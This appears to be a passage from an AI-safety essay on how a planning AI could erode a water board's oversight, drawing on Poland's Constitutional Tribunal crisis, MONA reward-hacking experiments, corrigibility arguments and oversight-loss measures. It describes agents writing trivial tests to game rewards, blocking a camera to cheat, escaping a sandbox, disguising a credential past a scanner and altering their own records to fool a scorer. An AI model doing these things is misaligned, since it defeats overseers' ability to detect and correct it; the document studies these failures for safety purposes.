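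The advisers also need access to information that doesn't pass through the executor. If an adviser asks for the raw pressure readings from the old district and the executor answers the request, the adviser is still relying on the party it is meant to check. The firm that sells the executor might also supply the advisers, write their instructions or decide when to replace them. Boeing's authorized representatives could see the engineering data but worked for the company they were judging. An AI adviser, by contrast, could have no tie to the executor but see only what the executor sends. A board that already has three advisers reading the weekly report might do better to spend the money for a fourth on a technician who collects water samples and brings the results straight to the board.

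## When lost oversight cannot be restored

A board that regrets relying on the executor's weekly report could send a technician to take water samples the following week. Other losses of oversight last for years or are permanent. The amount of technical work needed to undo a loss is a poor predictor of how long it will last.

### Three kinds of irreversibility

Sometimes the means of oversight no longer exist. For example, if the laboratory throws away the water samples it stored before step 8, nobody can measure what was in the water before software set the dose of disinfectant.

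In other cases, oversight can be restored, but doing so costs too much. The city could hire and train new crews, but as with overruling the executor, the board will accept the loss if restoring oversight costs more than the board expects to gain. This kind of irreversibility is a matter of degree, and a bigger budget can remove it.

The third kind arises when restoring oversight requires the oversight that the step removed. Suppose the dashboard has a list of accounts that may change its settings, and the executor tidies up by deleting the laboratory's account. Only accounts on the list may edit the list, and the executor now holds the only one, so only the executor can restore the laboratory's account. An engineer asked beforehand whether the change was reversible would have said yes, which was technically true because putting the line back would take a minute.

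The board can also keep its authority but not know that it should use it. Suppose somebody adds a one-line filter that hides one old district's alarms from the dashboard, the only place the board looks for alarms. The executor would remove the filter as soon as the board asked, but the board would first have to suspect that alarms were missing.

Neither change is permanent if somebody else can see it and undo it. A city council with its own administrator account could restore the laboratory's access in a day. So the board should ask who could reverse a step, and how they would learn that they needed to. Penalties that discourage AI systems from irreversible effects will miss such steps if they count only the technical difficulty of reversing them. Delay can also turn this kind of loss into one of the others, because while the filter hides the alarms, the dashboard replaces the detailed readings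 with averages and the people who knew the old district find other jobs.

### How long a loss lasts

Suppose that each month somebody notices a loss of oversight with probability *d*, and that whoever notices it manages to repair it that month with probability *r*. The loss then ends in any given month with probability *d* × *r*, so on average it lasts

1 / (*d* × *r*) months.

This assumes that somebody has to notice the problem again after each failed attempt. If the board instead keeps a list of known losses and tries again every month, the average is 1/*d* + 1/*r* − 1.

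| Chance of noticing (*d*) | Chance of repair (*r*) | Average length without a list | Average length with a list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 2.5 months | 2.25 months |
| 0.05 | 0.8 | 25 months | 20.25 months |
| 0.05 | 0.2 | 100 months | 24 months |

The plan for the water utility lowers both probabilities. Step 6 makes losses harder to notice, because the board reads only the executor's report, and step 5 makes them harder to repair, because the crews are gone. Without a list, a tenfold cut in *d* and a fourfold cut in *r* make the loss last forty times as long. The list shortens the loss by about a week in the first row and by more than six years in the last.

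Even these figures may be too optimistic, because *d* and *r* probably fall with time. For example, new board members who have never seen the laboratory's logs won't miss them. If the monthly chance that a loss ends starts at 4%, as in the second row, and shrinks by a tenth every month, there is about a 67% chance that nobody ever repairs it, even though repair was possible in every month.

The chance that someone notices can also rise, for instance when people fall ill and a doctor suspects the water. The board may then regain its oversight, but only after the harm that oversight should have prevented.

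### The value of waiting to learn

Economists have a standard argument for caution about irreversible actions. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher made it about environmental preservation in 1974, and Claude Henry made it about investment the same year. If people expect to know more later, keeping a choice open is worth more than comparing average payoffs today would suggest. The extra value is called quasi-option value.

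Suppose the laboratory's chlorine gauges cost 1 unit a year to run, and the board is planning for ten years. There is a 10% chance that the executor's monitoring has a serious fault, which would cost the city 60 units after the first year unless the gauges are in place. By the end of that year the board will know whether the fault exists.

If the board scraps the gauges now, it saves 10 units and expects to lose 6, which leaves 4. If it waits a year, there is a 90% chance that it finds no fault, scraps the gauges and saves the remaining 9 units. Otherwise it keeps them and avoids the damage. Waiting is therefore worth

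0.9 × 9 = 8.1 units.

If the board expected to learn nothing during the year, waiting would be worth only 9 − 6 = 3 units, and the board should scrap the gauges at once. The quasi-option value is therefore 8.1 − 3 = 5.1 units.

In the standard argument, people get the new information whatever they decide. A city deciding whether to flood a valley for a reservoir, for example, will find out how much its population grows either way. But the board may discover the fault through the gauges, so removing them could prevent it from finding out. The next table adds a third option, in which the board stores the gauges and can reinstall them at no cost.

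| | The board learns of the fault anyway | The board learns only from the gauges |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the gauges for a year, then decide | 8.1 | 8.1 |
| Scrap them now | 4 | 4 |
| Store them now, reinstall if needed | 9.1 | 4 |

If the board will hear about the fault even without the gauges, storing them is the best choice, because the board saves a year's running costs and loses nothing. If only the gauges can reveal the fault, the board never has a reason to take them out of storage, and it does no better than if it had scrapped them. If the board might hear about the fault some other way, storing the gauges is better than waiting only when that way is more than 80% likely to work.

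The argument can also favour acting early, since some steps produce information. When the executor runs one district's pumps in step 3, the board learns things about the executor that it would not learn from another year of studying the plan. The case for delay is strongest when a step both closes off a choice and removes the evidence the board would need to make that choice.

### Poland's Constitutional Tribunal from 2015

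Poland's Constitutional Tribunal is a long and public example of a reviewer that lost its ability to review. Its job is to decide whether laws are compatible with the constitution. The Sejm, the lower house of parliament, elects its 15 judges for nine-year terms, and the president swears them in.

The Venice Commission's *Opinion on Amendments to the Act of 25 June 2015* (2016) records how the dispute over Poland's Constitutional Tribunal began. The Commission advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law. On 8 October 2015, at its last session, the outgoing Sejm elected five judges, two of them to seats that would fall vacant only after the new Sejm had met. President Andrzej Duda did not swear in any of them. The Law and Justice party then won the parliamentary election, and the new Sejm declared the election of the five judges invalid. On 2 December it elected five other judges,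 although the Tribunal had asked it to wait. The next day the Tribunal ruled that the old Sejm had been entitled to fill three of the seats but not the other two.

On 22 December the Sejm passed a law that required 13 of the Tribunal's 15 judges to hear most cases, a two-thirds majority for full-bench decisions, and cases to be taken in the order they arrived. The law took effect immediately. But the Tribunal had only 12 sitting judges, because three seats were still in dispute. If it had obeyed the new law, it could not have met to decide whether that law was constitutional.

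The Venice Commission illustrated the danger with an imaginary one-line law: "herewith, constitutional control is abandoned - this law enters into force immediately". It argued that a constitutional court must be able to judge such a law before applying it. The Tribunal judged the December amendments before applying them, and on 9 March 2016 it found them unconstitutional.

The government then refused to publish the ruling. The Venice Commission's *Opinion on the Act on the Constitutional Tribunal* (2016) describes what followed. The government withheld another 21 judgments because the Tribunal had not followed the December amendments, which the unpublished ruling had struck down. In July the Sejm passed a new act on the Tribunal, and in August the Tribunal annulled parts of it. The prime minister refused to publish that ruling too, for the same reason. The Supreme Court's judges nevertheless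 resolved that unpublished rulings were binding, and the Supreme Administrative Court applied one.

Law and Justice did have arguments on its side. The Tribunal agreed that the old Sejm had filled two seats unlawfully. An expert team set up by the Sejm's speaker found that the Tribunal's president had no legal basis for keeping the new judges from hearing cases. When the Tribunal set the amendments aside, two of the new judges dissented, arguing that it had to apply a law already in force. Their argument is reasonable for most laws, but it would also protect the one-line law from any review.

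The resistance did not last. Julia Przyłębska, one of the judges elected that December, became the Tribunal's president in late 2016, and judges elected to the three disputed seats took part in its work. Nine years later, the Court of Justice of the European Union (2025) held in *The Polish Constitutional Court infringed several fundamental principles of EU law* that the Tribunal was not independent and impartial because of serious irregularities in the appointments of three judges and the president. Notes from Poland (2025) reported that a former Law and Justice prime minister called the ruling a "usurpation" of power.

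The clearest examples of laws that escaped independent review concerned other courts. Rule of Law's *Poland*, a speech by a critic who admits to not being neutral, describes how the government then took over the Supreme Court and the National Council of the Judiciary, which proposes new judges. In 2017 the Sejm gave itself the power to choose the Council's judicial members, whom judges had chosen before. The speech also mentions new surveillance laws and limits on protest. People could still challenge such laws before the Tribunal, and nobody can say which of them the earlier Tribunal would have annulled.

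Poland is an imperfect comparison for the water board. Parliament imposed the changes on the Tribunal, whereas the board votes for its own loss of oversight. The politicians also had open motives, which a planner may lack. And everybody noticed the changes at once, so *d* was close to 1. The case is therefore evidence of how hard repair can be, but it provides very little evidence about losses that nobody notices.

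### Attempts at restoration since 2023

A coalition led by Donald Tusk took office in late 2023 and promised to reform the Tribunal. Its majority passed two laws for this purpose in September 2024. Duda did not sign them and sent them to the Tribunal for review, according to Portfolio's *Új elnöke van a lengyel Alkotmánybíróságnak* (2024). The reform therefore needed the approval of the Tribunal itself.

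Tusk's government had also stopped publishing the Tribunal's rulings, saying they were invalid. Przyłębska counted 21 unpublished rulings in the months before she left office that December.

The coalition could not simply replace the judges either. The Venice Commission warned in December 2024 that removing all of them would breach European standards, though it accepted the removal of those appointed to seats that were already filled, according to ČT24's *Polská ústavní krize. Jak reagovaly evropské instituce?*. The remaining option was to wait for the judges' nine-year terms to end. As of April 2026, the coalition could not hope to tip the balance until early 2027, as European Pravda's *Як Польща отримала новий "фронт" у війні президента та уряду* (2026) explained.

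Some of the loss was already beyond repair. The three judges whom the old Sejm had validly elected in 2015 never took their seats, and their terms ran out in 2024, according to Infor.pl's *Sędziowie, dublerzy i wakaty. Kto jest kim w Trybunale Konstytucyjnym?*

In March 2026 the Sejm elected six new judges. Karol Nawrocki, the president since 2025 and an ally of Law and Justice, accepted the oaths of two. His office cited doubts about how parliament had elected the other four and argued that two were enough for a full bench, according to Anews' *Poland heads for constitutional crisis as gov’t bypasses president on judge swearing-in* (2026). Infostart's *Alkotmányos káosz fenyeget Lengyelországban* (2026) reported that a full bench needs 11 judges and that nine from the Law and Justice years were still sitting. With two more, the Tribunal could decide its most important cases while those nine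 kept a large majority.

The other four took their oaths in parliament, but the Tribunal's president, Bogdan Święczkowski, would not let them hear cases. In May the European Court of Human Rights ordered the Polish authorities to stop obstructing them while it considered their case, ČT24 reports, and Nawrocki's office disputed the court's power to intervene. In October the Venice Commission, which can only advise, supported the four in its *Opinion on the powers of the President* (2026). It found that Poland's president may not question parliament's choice, and that judges may take the oath without him if he refuses to receive it.

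On 30 October, a group of the new judges entered the Tribunal's building amid protests and riots. One of them, Anna Korwin-Piotrowska, declared the Tribunal's leaders incapable of acting properly. She invoked a rule that lets the judge with the longest judicial experience stand in as head, and suspended the president and vice-president for 30 days (Jaraczewski, 2026, *The Oath “Towards” the President and the Suspension of the Chief Justice*). Nawrocki called it a "forcible takeover", while Tusk said there was no other way (The Straits Times, *Poland's president accuses Tusk of forced takeover of country's top court*).

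In *What the Oath-Taking Opinion Really Means*, Sadurski (2026) argues against always following the existing rules, because strict obedience to laws that a former majority wrote to keep its power can preserve a situation nobody should accept. He is a member of the Venice Commission and welcomes its October opinion. But a majority that bypasses disputed rules to restore a court also shows the next majority how to bypass them. Critics already had a reason to doubt the coalition's restraint, since parliament had appointed an ally of Tusk to the Tribunal in September.

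On 26 November a disciplinary court of the Tribunal ruled that Święczkowski's suspension was lawful and suspended him for 12 months, according to OKO.press's *TK zawiesił prezesa Święczkowskiego na 12 miesięcy* (2026). The court is part of the Tribunal, whose leadership is in dispute, so its ruling may not persuade the other side.

By then thousands of cases were waiting. Rzeczpospolita's *Tysiące spraw czekają w TK. Ośmioro sędziów zdecydowało o ważnych zmianach* (2026) reported that on 4 December, almost eleven years after the Sejm set the quorum at 13, eight judges adopted a plan for sharing out the cases. They were still three short of a full bench.

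## Why a planner would propose such steps

The politicians who changed Poland's Constitutional Tribunal did so deliberately. A planner could weaken the water board's oversight without aiming to, because oversight costs money and the city has asked for a cheaper plan. It could also do so because its training rewarded it for getting later steps approved. Fixing one of these causes may not fix the other.

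### Oversight as a cost to cut

Suppose the city scores each draft plan by the money it saves, minus the forecast cost of any harm. Over the life of the plan, the manual crews cost $700,000, the laboratory's separate logs $200,000, and the staff time for independent reports $100,000. A draft that drops all three scores $1 million higher. Unless dropping them lowers some other part of the score, any thorough search for a high-scoring plan will find one that drops them.

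An accurate forecast would lower the score, because weaker review lets more faults through. In the earlier example of a plan with a 10% chance of a $50 million fault, cutting the board's catch rate from 90% to 30% raised the expected loss by $3 million. If dropping the three safeguards does the same here, they are well worth their cost. But a planner that puts the chance of a fault at 1% forecasts a rise of only $0.3 million and drops them. The break-even chance of a fault is about 3.3%. Planners may well underestimate the chance, because they fix the faults they can find and don't know about the ones that remain.

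The same thing can happen even if no draft was designed to make the saving, when people choose among many drafts as in Drexler's model. Suppose each draft has a 10% chance of omitting each of the three safeguards, independently. On average, one draft in 1,000 omits all three, so the chance that at least one does is 63% among 1,000 drafts and over 99% among 5,000. If the drafts are otherwise equally good, one that omits all three is the cheapest, and the city picks it. Real drafts differ in many other ways, which weakens the effect, but a city that searches more drafts for savings should still expect to lose more oversight.

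The obvious remedy is to give oversight a value in the score, but that value has to be high enough for each safeguard. If the city deducts $300,000 for every safeguard a draft drops, the search will keep the logs and the reports but still retire the crews, because retiring them raises the score by more than $300,000. Some proposed designs go further and rank oversight ahead of every other goal.

People who run monitoring face the same pressure. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a monitor that can pause an AI system during a long task. OpenAI made the first version deliberately conservative. It has since tuned the monitor to interrupt people less, and says this did not weaken the safeguards. Engineers can count unnecessary interruptions, but they may never learn of a problem the monitor missed.

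### How later rewards can favour an earlier step

Developers train many AI systems by reinforcement learning. The system acts, receives a numerical reward, and training makes highly rewarded behaviour more likely. Training usually also credits an action with rewards that come later, since a good opening move in chess, for example, may lead to a reward only at the end of the game.

Suppose developers reward a planner with up to 1 point for each step the board approves. At step 4, the planner can propose merging the sensor logs or keeping them separate. The board slightly prefers separate logs, so keeping them separate earns 1 point and merging them earns 0.9. Steps 8, 9 and 10 are all faulty. The board approves each of them with probability 0.1 if the logs are separate and 0.7 if they are merged.

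| Version of step 4 | Reward now | Expected reward from steps 8 to 10 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the logs separate | 1 | 0.3 | 1.3 |
| Merge the logs | 0.9 | 2.1 | 3.0 |

Training on the total favours plans that merge the logs because they score better over many training runs, even though the board prefers the other version. The planner doesn't have to understand why they score better.

A planner trained on these totals could learn to remove a sensor that costs nothing to keep, or even to spend money on removing it, whereas a planner that only cuts costs would leave the sensor in place.

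This second cause requires training to connect step 4 with the rewards for steps 8 to 10. In a real city, years might pass between those steps, and few developers would wait that long. The connection is more plausible if they train the planner on simulated projects, which can compress years into minutes. The planner must also have something to gain from weaker review, which it would not if its later steps were all sound, because the board would approve them anyway.

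### Training that ignores later rewards

In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) propose cutting this connection. They define reward hacking as an agent earning a high reward in a way its designers would not want if they understood it. In multi-step reward hacking, the agent needs at least two steps to earn the reward. Merging the logs and then proposing a faulty step 8 would be an example.

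Let *r*<sub>*j*</sub> be the reward for the action at step *j*, and let *T* be the last step. At step *i*, ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the action with the highest value of

*r*<sub>*i*</sub> + E[*γr*<sub>*i*+1</sub> + *γ*<sup>2</sup>*r*<sub>*i*+2</sub> + … + *γ*<sup>*T*−*i*</sup>*r*<sub>*T*</sub>],

where E means the expected value and *γ*, a number between 0 and 1, gives less weight to later rewards. MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", looks for the action with the highest value of

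*r*<sup>I</sup><sub>*i*</sub> + *r*<sup>A</sup><sub>*i*</sub>.

The first term is the immediate reward. The second is approval, an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. Overseers may look as far ahead as they like, but they must make this estimate without seeing what the action led to. The agent can therefore learn to act for the long term, but only to the extent that the overseer can see why its actions help.

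Farquhar and colleagues prove a theorem about what an agent has reason to influence under each kind of training. They draw a diagram with arrows from each action to the states it affects, from each state to the next, and from states to rewards. An agent has a control incentive over something if it could get more reward by controlling that thing. Such an incentive can exist if and only if the diagram has a path of arrows from the action, through that thing, to a reward included in the agent's objective.

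If *s*<sub>*i*</sub> is the state that action *a*<sub>*i*</sub> directly affects, ordinary training has a path

*a*<sub>*i*</sub> → *s*<sub>*i*</sub> → *s*<sub>*i*+1</sub> → … → *s*<sub>*j*</sub> → *r*<sub>*j*</sub>

for every later step *j*. The agent therefore has a control incentive over every state from *s*<sub>*i*</sub> to *s*<sub>*T*</sub> and every reward from *r*<sub>*i*</sub> to *r*<sub>*T*</sub>. Under MONA, the only paths that end in a reward that counts are

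*a*<sub>*i*</sub> → *s*<sub>*i*</sub> → *r*<sup>I</sup><sub>*i*</sub> and *a*<sub>*i*</sub> → *s*<sub>*i*</sub> → *r*<sup>A</sup><sub>*i*</sub>.

The agent has a control incentive over *s*<sub>*i*</sub> and these two rewards, but none over *s*<sub>*i*+1</sub>, …, *s*<sub>*T*</sub> or *r*<sub>*i*+1</sub>, …, *r*<sub>*T*</sub>. At step 4, a planner trained this way would gain nothing from how the board judges step 8. It would still gain from a high rating for step 4, so it would have an incentive to make the merger look better than it is.

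### An agent that writes its own tests

In the first experiment, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash solved programming problems in two steps. It first wrote ten tests, each pairing an input with the correct output. A second model scored the tests for validity and correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered. Gemini then wrote a program, and its main reward was the share of its own tests that the program passed.

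One problem in the data is to write a program that determines whether a triangle is isosceles. An agent could write ten correct tests that all use isosceles triangles, and a program that always outputs "true" would pass them all.

Ordinary training produced this kind of behaviour. The agent learned to write correct but trivial tests, and then programs that passed them without solving the problem. Its measured reward was high, but its programs did badly on a separate set of better tests. The agent trained with MONA had a lower measured reward but did better on the separate tests. Farquhar and colleagues ran each method ten times with the same step-by-step rewards. Unlike ordinary training, MONA did not credit the test-writing step with the reward for the program.

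This experiment is close to an example of a step that weakens oversight and still passes review. The agent wrote the tests for its own next step, and the second model scored them highly because every test was correct. But the experimenters had deliberately left coverage out of the review, so the result doesn't show how often a reviewer would miss gaps in coverage. They also told the agent that it was a bad programmer and should write an incorrect solution, because it was otherwise too good for training to improve it. They believe this subtly affected its learning.

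### The blocked camera

The second experiment was a grid game with two boxes and a hole. The experimenters wanted the agent to push one box into the hole. A camera monitored the hole, and the game ended when it detected a box going in. The agent earned 1 point for each box in the hole and lost 0.01 points for every step. If the agent first blocked the camera's view with a box, it could then push both boxes into the hole.

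Suppose the intended solution takes 6 steps, and blocking the camera and then scoring twice takes 20. The totals are

1 − 0.06 = 0.94 and 2 − 0.20 = 1.80.

Cheating earns the agent more reward over the whole game, but the steps that block the camera earn none when the agent takes them. Training reinforces those steps only if it credits them with the reward from the second box.

Farquhar and colleagues varied the optimisation horizon, the number of steps whose rewards count in the agent's objective. As approval, they used the value of each position to an agent that plays as intended. With accurate approval, the agent with a one-step horizon (MONA) learned the intended solution, while agents with longer horizons were more likely to block the camera. When the approval was noisy, the agent needed a longer horizon to perform well. Even with a lot of noise, they found a horizon at which the agent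 performed well without cheating.

A longer planning horizon can make up for poor approval, but it also makes tampering more attractive. On a small grid, the experimenters could see at what horizon tampering began and use a shorter one. This would be much harder for developers of a planner for a whole city.

They also trained a neural network on the game. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) gives the figures from their published data. Ordinary training led to cheating in 91.5% of games and the intended solution in 7.7%, while MONA led to no cheating and the intended solution in 99.9%. A third task, on loan applications, showed the same contrast.

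### What MONA leaves unsolved

MONA does not prevent reward hacking within a single step. In the coding task, the agent could still write a program that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected answers. This hack needs no preparation at the test-writing step. Farquhar and colleagues therefore recommend steps no larger than an overseer can evaluate accurately.

Suppose a planner writes all ten steps of the water plan at once, and developers give it a single reward after the executor has carried out the whole plan. Training then treats the plan as one action. A short horizon makes no difference, because the reward for that action already includes the board's opinion after step 4 weakened its judgement. To avoid this, the developers would have to reward the steps separately or have people rate the written plan before any of it runs.

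Approval also must not depend on results. In one test, Farquhar and colleagues had a fixed model finish the task after the agent's action and based approval on the outcome. Multi-step reward hacking returned, because the agent learned to influence what the fixed model did next. The water board could make a similar mistake in trying to be rigorous, if it waited a year and then rated step 4 by its effects on the water supply. By then, the figures would come from the merged dashboard.

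MONA may also reduce performance. In AlphaGo's second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol, the program's 37th move looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer who thought it a blunder would not have approved it. Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA does at least as well as copying an expert, if the expert's valuations supply the approval and training works perfectly. But ordinary training can find good strategies that no expert would have recognised. In 2025 they advised against using MONA on current systems because they thought better monitoring would be enough for those. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) also accepts the loss of performance, and adds that a highly powerful agent could still exploit approval feedback. A city comparing two planners might well buy the one that promises larger savings, even if it was trained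 without MONA.

Removing the incentive doesn't make the board notice a step that weakens its later reviews. In the earlier example, the separate logs earn 1 point and the merger earns 0.9 before the board's approval is added. Suppose the board gives the separate logs no extra approval. If it foresees the damage to its later reviews and gives the merger −1, the merger's total is −0.1 and training favours the separate logs. If it sees only a system that will be cheaper to maintain and gives the merger +0.5, the total is 1.4 and training favours the merger.

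For the same reason, a planner trained with MONA can still propose such a step to save money. If savings count as an immediate reward, step 5 is rewarded at once for saving the crews' wages, and only the board's disapproval can count against it. MONA also doesn't guarantee good behaviour when the incentive is gone, because an agent may find a multi-step hack by chance or have picked up a tendency towards such hacks elsewhere in its training.

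Heath's follow-up used a model to give approval instead of an exact calculation. He trained simple classifiers to predict whether an action would lead to the intended behaviour or to cheating, and used the difference between the two predictions as the reward. In the best run, the agent never cheated but reached the intended solution in only 11.9% of games. That run had 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, so the agent may not have learned enough to succeed at either. Most of the results come from a single run of each setting, and it is unclear whether longer training would bring back the intended behaviour, the cheating or both.

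### Whether approval protects oversight by itself

Christiano (2017), in *Corrigibility*, gives a reason to be more hopeful about agents that act on people's approval. He calls an agent corrigible if it helps people correct their mistakes, stay informed about what it does and remain in effective control. He considers an agent that chooses actions by predicting how happy its overseer would be with each one. His argument runs roughly as follows:

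1. The overseer wants to stay informed and in control.
2. The agent acts on the overseer's short-term preferences, including preferences about how the agent itself behaves.
3. The agent can predict these preferences well enough.
4. It will therefore keep the overseer informed and in control.

Such an agent turns off when the overseer presses the off button, because the overseer wants it to. Christiano thinks premise 3 is fairly safe, because judging whether a proposed action would mislead someone is easier than inventing a clever deception. He also expects more capable agents to predict better. By contrast, an agent meant to share people's long-term goals, which accepts correction only as a means to those goals, could become an adversary if its goals differed even slightly from theirs.

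He adds that small errors in an agent's idea of what the overseer wants should shrink. Even an agent with only a rough idea knows that the overseer would want it to be more accurate, so the agent will help improve it and will build successors that do the same. He compares this to walking along the bottom of a ravine, where a small step to one side doesn't lead to a fall.

The first premise is true of most overseers in general, but it may not settle a particular case. The water board will say it wants to remain in control if asked, but it may also agree to retire the crews and save $700,000. If it would agree, a planner that predicts approval perfectly would propose step 5. Christiano's clearest case is an agent that considers an action because it is manipulative, which the overseer would object to on learning the reason. The planner's reason for step 5 is the saving, which the board already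 knows about, so learning the reason would give it no new grounds to object.

The answer also depends on what the overseer knows. The board might refuse step 5 if told that it would no longer have anyone to shut a valve against the executor's instructions. A planner that predicts the board's informed answer would then keep the crews. This works for effects that somebody can describe in advance, but much less well for the opaque alarm software considered earlier, since the planner may not know what the board would need to be told.

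Premise 2 raises a difficulty about training. Christiano starts with a "benign" agent, one that already optimises in accordance with people's preferences. If people are unhappy with how corrigible it is, it has by definition misunderstood those preferences. But rewarding an agent for high ratings could produce one that seeks high ratings instead. The two agents would behave alike only while the board could tell good steps from bad ones. MONA's theorem is relevant because even a short-sighted agent still has an incentive to influence its current rating.

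Christiano acknowledges part of this problem. He limits his argument mostly to situations like those in training, and relies on other methods to make the agent's predictions reliable elsewhere. He considers adversarial training, which exposes a system during training to cases chosen to make it fail, the most plausible of these methods. He also discusses an objection from Eliezer Yudkowsky, another early writer on AI risk, though neither of them supports his position with an experiment. Yudkowsky objects that a principle that works in a weaker system could lead to extreme behaviour in a more intelligent one. Christiano replies that corrigibility would shape how the agent reasons, rather than being an explicit principle that the agent applies and might later reinterpret.

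The claim that errors shrink also depends on the overseer still being able to correct them. After steps 4 to 6, the board still wants better information, but it may not know what it is missing. If the planner keeps learning from the board's approvals, it learns from reactions to reports the executor wrote. Having the planner predict what today's board wants for its future oversight would be safer than training it on whatever each later board approves.

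Christiano's argument therefore gives some reason to expect an approval-trained planner to avoid steps the board would recognise as sabotage, but much less reason to expect it to avoid steps that weaken oversight in ways the board would welcome.

### Incidents at OpenAI in 2026

Real AI systems have recently got around their overseers' controls, so incident reports might show whether they also weaken review through approved steps. In its July post on long-horizon models, OpenAI describes a model built to work on its own for very long periods. During limited internal use, the model ignored an instruction to post its results only on a workplace messaging service. It found a weakness in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and used that to publish the results on a public site. On another task, it disguised a credential to get past a security scanner while trying to obtain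 other systems' private solutions.

OpenAI paused access to the model and built the monitor mentioned earlier, which follows a whole run instead of judging one action at a time. It then replayed a small set of earlier cases with the new safeguards, which caught considerably more unwanted actions. OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity.

OpenAI concludes that each step can look acceptable while the sequence leads to something nobody would approve. That supports checking properties of the whole run. But OpenAI reports no approved step that weakened later review. In the second case, the model got past a scanner without changing how well the scanner worked.

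The attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, is a closer example. In July, OpenAI tested the hacking ability of AI agents it had meant to keep isolated from one another. METR, which studies the capabilities and risks of AI systems, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 of the agents discovered a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack. OpenAI had unintentionally given many of the agents impossible tasks, and they looked for ways to fool the automated scorer. METR concludes that the attack's main purpose was apparently to learn how the scorer worked.

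Some agents also tampered with the records of what they had done. METR found altered entries in about 7% of roughly 1,300 transcripts. The alterations it saw were small tests, though it may have missed better-hidden ones. Whenever METR saw agents explain their interest in changing the records, the agents wanted to trick the automated scorer and did not mention deceiving people. They believed the scorer would check how they had obtained their answers, but METR understands that OpenAI had not implemented that check.

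Nobody approved the tampering, so it is only indirect evidence about plan steps. It does show that some AI agents will try to control the evidence they expect to be judged by. But OpenAI had asked these agents to hack software, which is quite different from asking for a water plan. Some of them also risked failing their own tasks by running experiments to get information for the others. We wouldn't expect that if each agent were simply maximising its own score, although some believed they had no score left to lose.

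METR did not investigate how training had produced this behaviour. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that OpenAI found training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their own environment. This makes it more plausible that training incentives lead planners to propose such steps, but rewarding a break-in differs from rewarding an approved step that weakens review.

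People made the approved decisions that did reduce protection, and no planner had proposed them. OpenAI explains in its technical report on the incident that it had disabled certain safeguards so that the test would measure what the models could really do. On 27 June, during an earlier run, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious network activity. Staff traced it to agents passing messages through a software service, and advised that the run didn't have to stop. OpenAI took the service offline on 5 July after finding that agents had compromised it, and resumed its hacking tests two days later with new restrictions. By 8 July, agents had found another way to exchange messages and reach the internet.

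All of these reports concern one company's systems. They are also unlikely to include steps that weakened oversight with managers' approval, because companies usually write incident reports after an alarm or a breach. If a planner proposed retiring a monitor to save money and managers agreed, there might be no alarm, and the only record might be a line in the budget. The absence of such cases from incident reports is therefore only weak evidence that they are rare.

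## Measuring and approving changes to oversight

To avoid giving up oversight without noticing, the water board would need a way to measure how much oversight a step removes and a rule about who may approve the loss. Researchers have proposed several measures, mostly for constraining AI agents. These help the board see what it could lose, but they only work if someone already knows which changes matter. Approval rules are cruder, but the board can use them without an exact score.

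### Penalising changes in what can be achieved

*Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (Turner et al., 2019) introduced attainable utility preservation (AUP), a way to discourage an AI agent from causing side effects that its designers forgot to forbid. The designers choose several auxiliary goals, which don't have to be ones that anybody wants. If an action greatly changes how well the agent could pursue many of them, it probably also has a large effect on things people care about.

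Let *Q*<sub>*i*</sub>(*s*, *a*) be how well the agent could do at auxiliary goal *i* after taking action *a* in state *s*, and let *a*<sub>0</sub> be doing nothing. The penalty adds up the changes across all the goals:

Σ<sub>*i*</sub> |*Q*<sub>*i*</sub>(*s*, *a*) − *Q*<sub>*i*</sub>(*s*, *a*<sub>0</sub>)|.

After some rescaling, the agent subtracts *λ* times this penalty from its reward. A larger *λ* makes it more cautious.

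The board could do the same calculation for its own abilities instead of the agent's. Suppose it has a 90% chance of noticing a bad dose of disinfectant in time and a 95% chance of getting any given valve shut by hand. Step 5, which retires the manual crews, cuts the chance of shutting a valve to 20% and doesn't affect the chance of noticing a bad dose, so the penalty is 0.75. If *λ* is $1 million, the deduction is $750,000, which outweighs the $700,000 that the city saves on crews. If *λ* is $500,000, the deduction is $375,000 and step 5 goes ahead, so the decision depends on the value of *λ*, which the calculation doesn't determine.

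Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, list this as one of AUP's three main limitations. The others are that somebody has to compute all the *Q* values, and that AUP offers no guarantee about how often bad outcomes occur. They replace the *Q* values with scores from any collection of overseers, such as small AI models or simple safety checks, and adjust *λ* after every action:

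*λ*<sub>*t*+1</sub> = *λ*<sub>*t*</sub> + *η*(*ℓ*<sub>*t*</sub> − *α*).

Here *ℓ*<sub>*t*</sub> is the loss from the latest action (say 1 if it did harm and 0 if it didn't), *α* is the target, meaning the rate of harm people are willing to accept, and *η* sets the size of the adjustments. With a target of 5%, one harmful action raises *λ* by as much as 19 harmless ones lower it. Overman and Bayati prove that the average loss settles at or below the target if a cautious enough agent always falls back on something safe. In their tests on software tasks, weaker overseers constrained a stronger agent that the experimenters had deliberately misaligned, and the rate of violations closely matched the target.

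The guarantee covers only the losses that somebody observes. Suppose 20% of the executor's actions do harm, but after step 4 the merged dashboard shows only a quarter of them. The board then sees a rate of 5%, which meets the target, and leaves *λ* unchanged while the executor does harm at four times the permitted rate. Meeting the target on average also offers little protection if one violation permanently removes the board's ability to stop later ones.

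### Counting the changes people can still make

Turner has also suggested measuring how far people can still change an agent's policy, meaning its rule for choosing actions. His measure is

max *I*(people's policy now; the agent's policy at a later time *n*),

where *I* is mutual information, the number of bits that one thing reveals about another. The maximum covers all the ways people might choose among the policies they are able to think of. If what people do now has no effect on the agent's later policy, the score is zero.

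For example, if the board can reliably make the executor adopt any one of eight pumping timetables, the board has log<sub>2</sub> 8 = 3 bits of control over the timetable. If an update leaves the board able to choose between only two, it has 1 bit. If the executor follows the same timetable whatever the board orders, the board has 0 bits.

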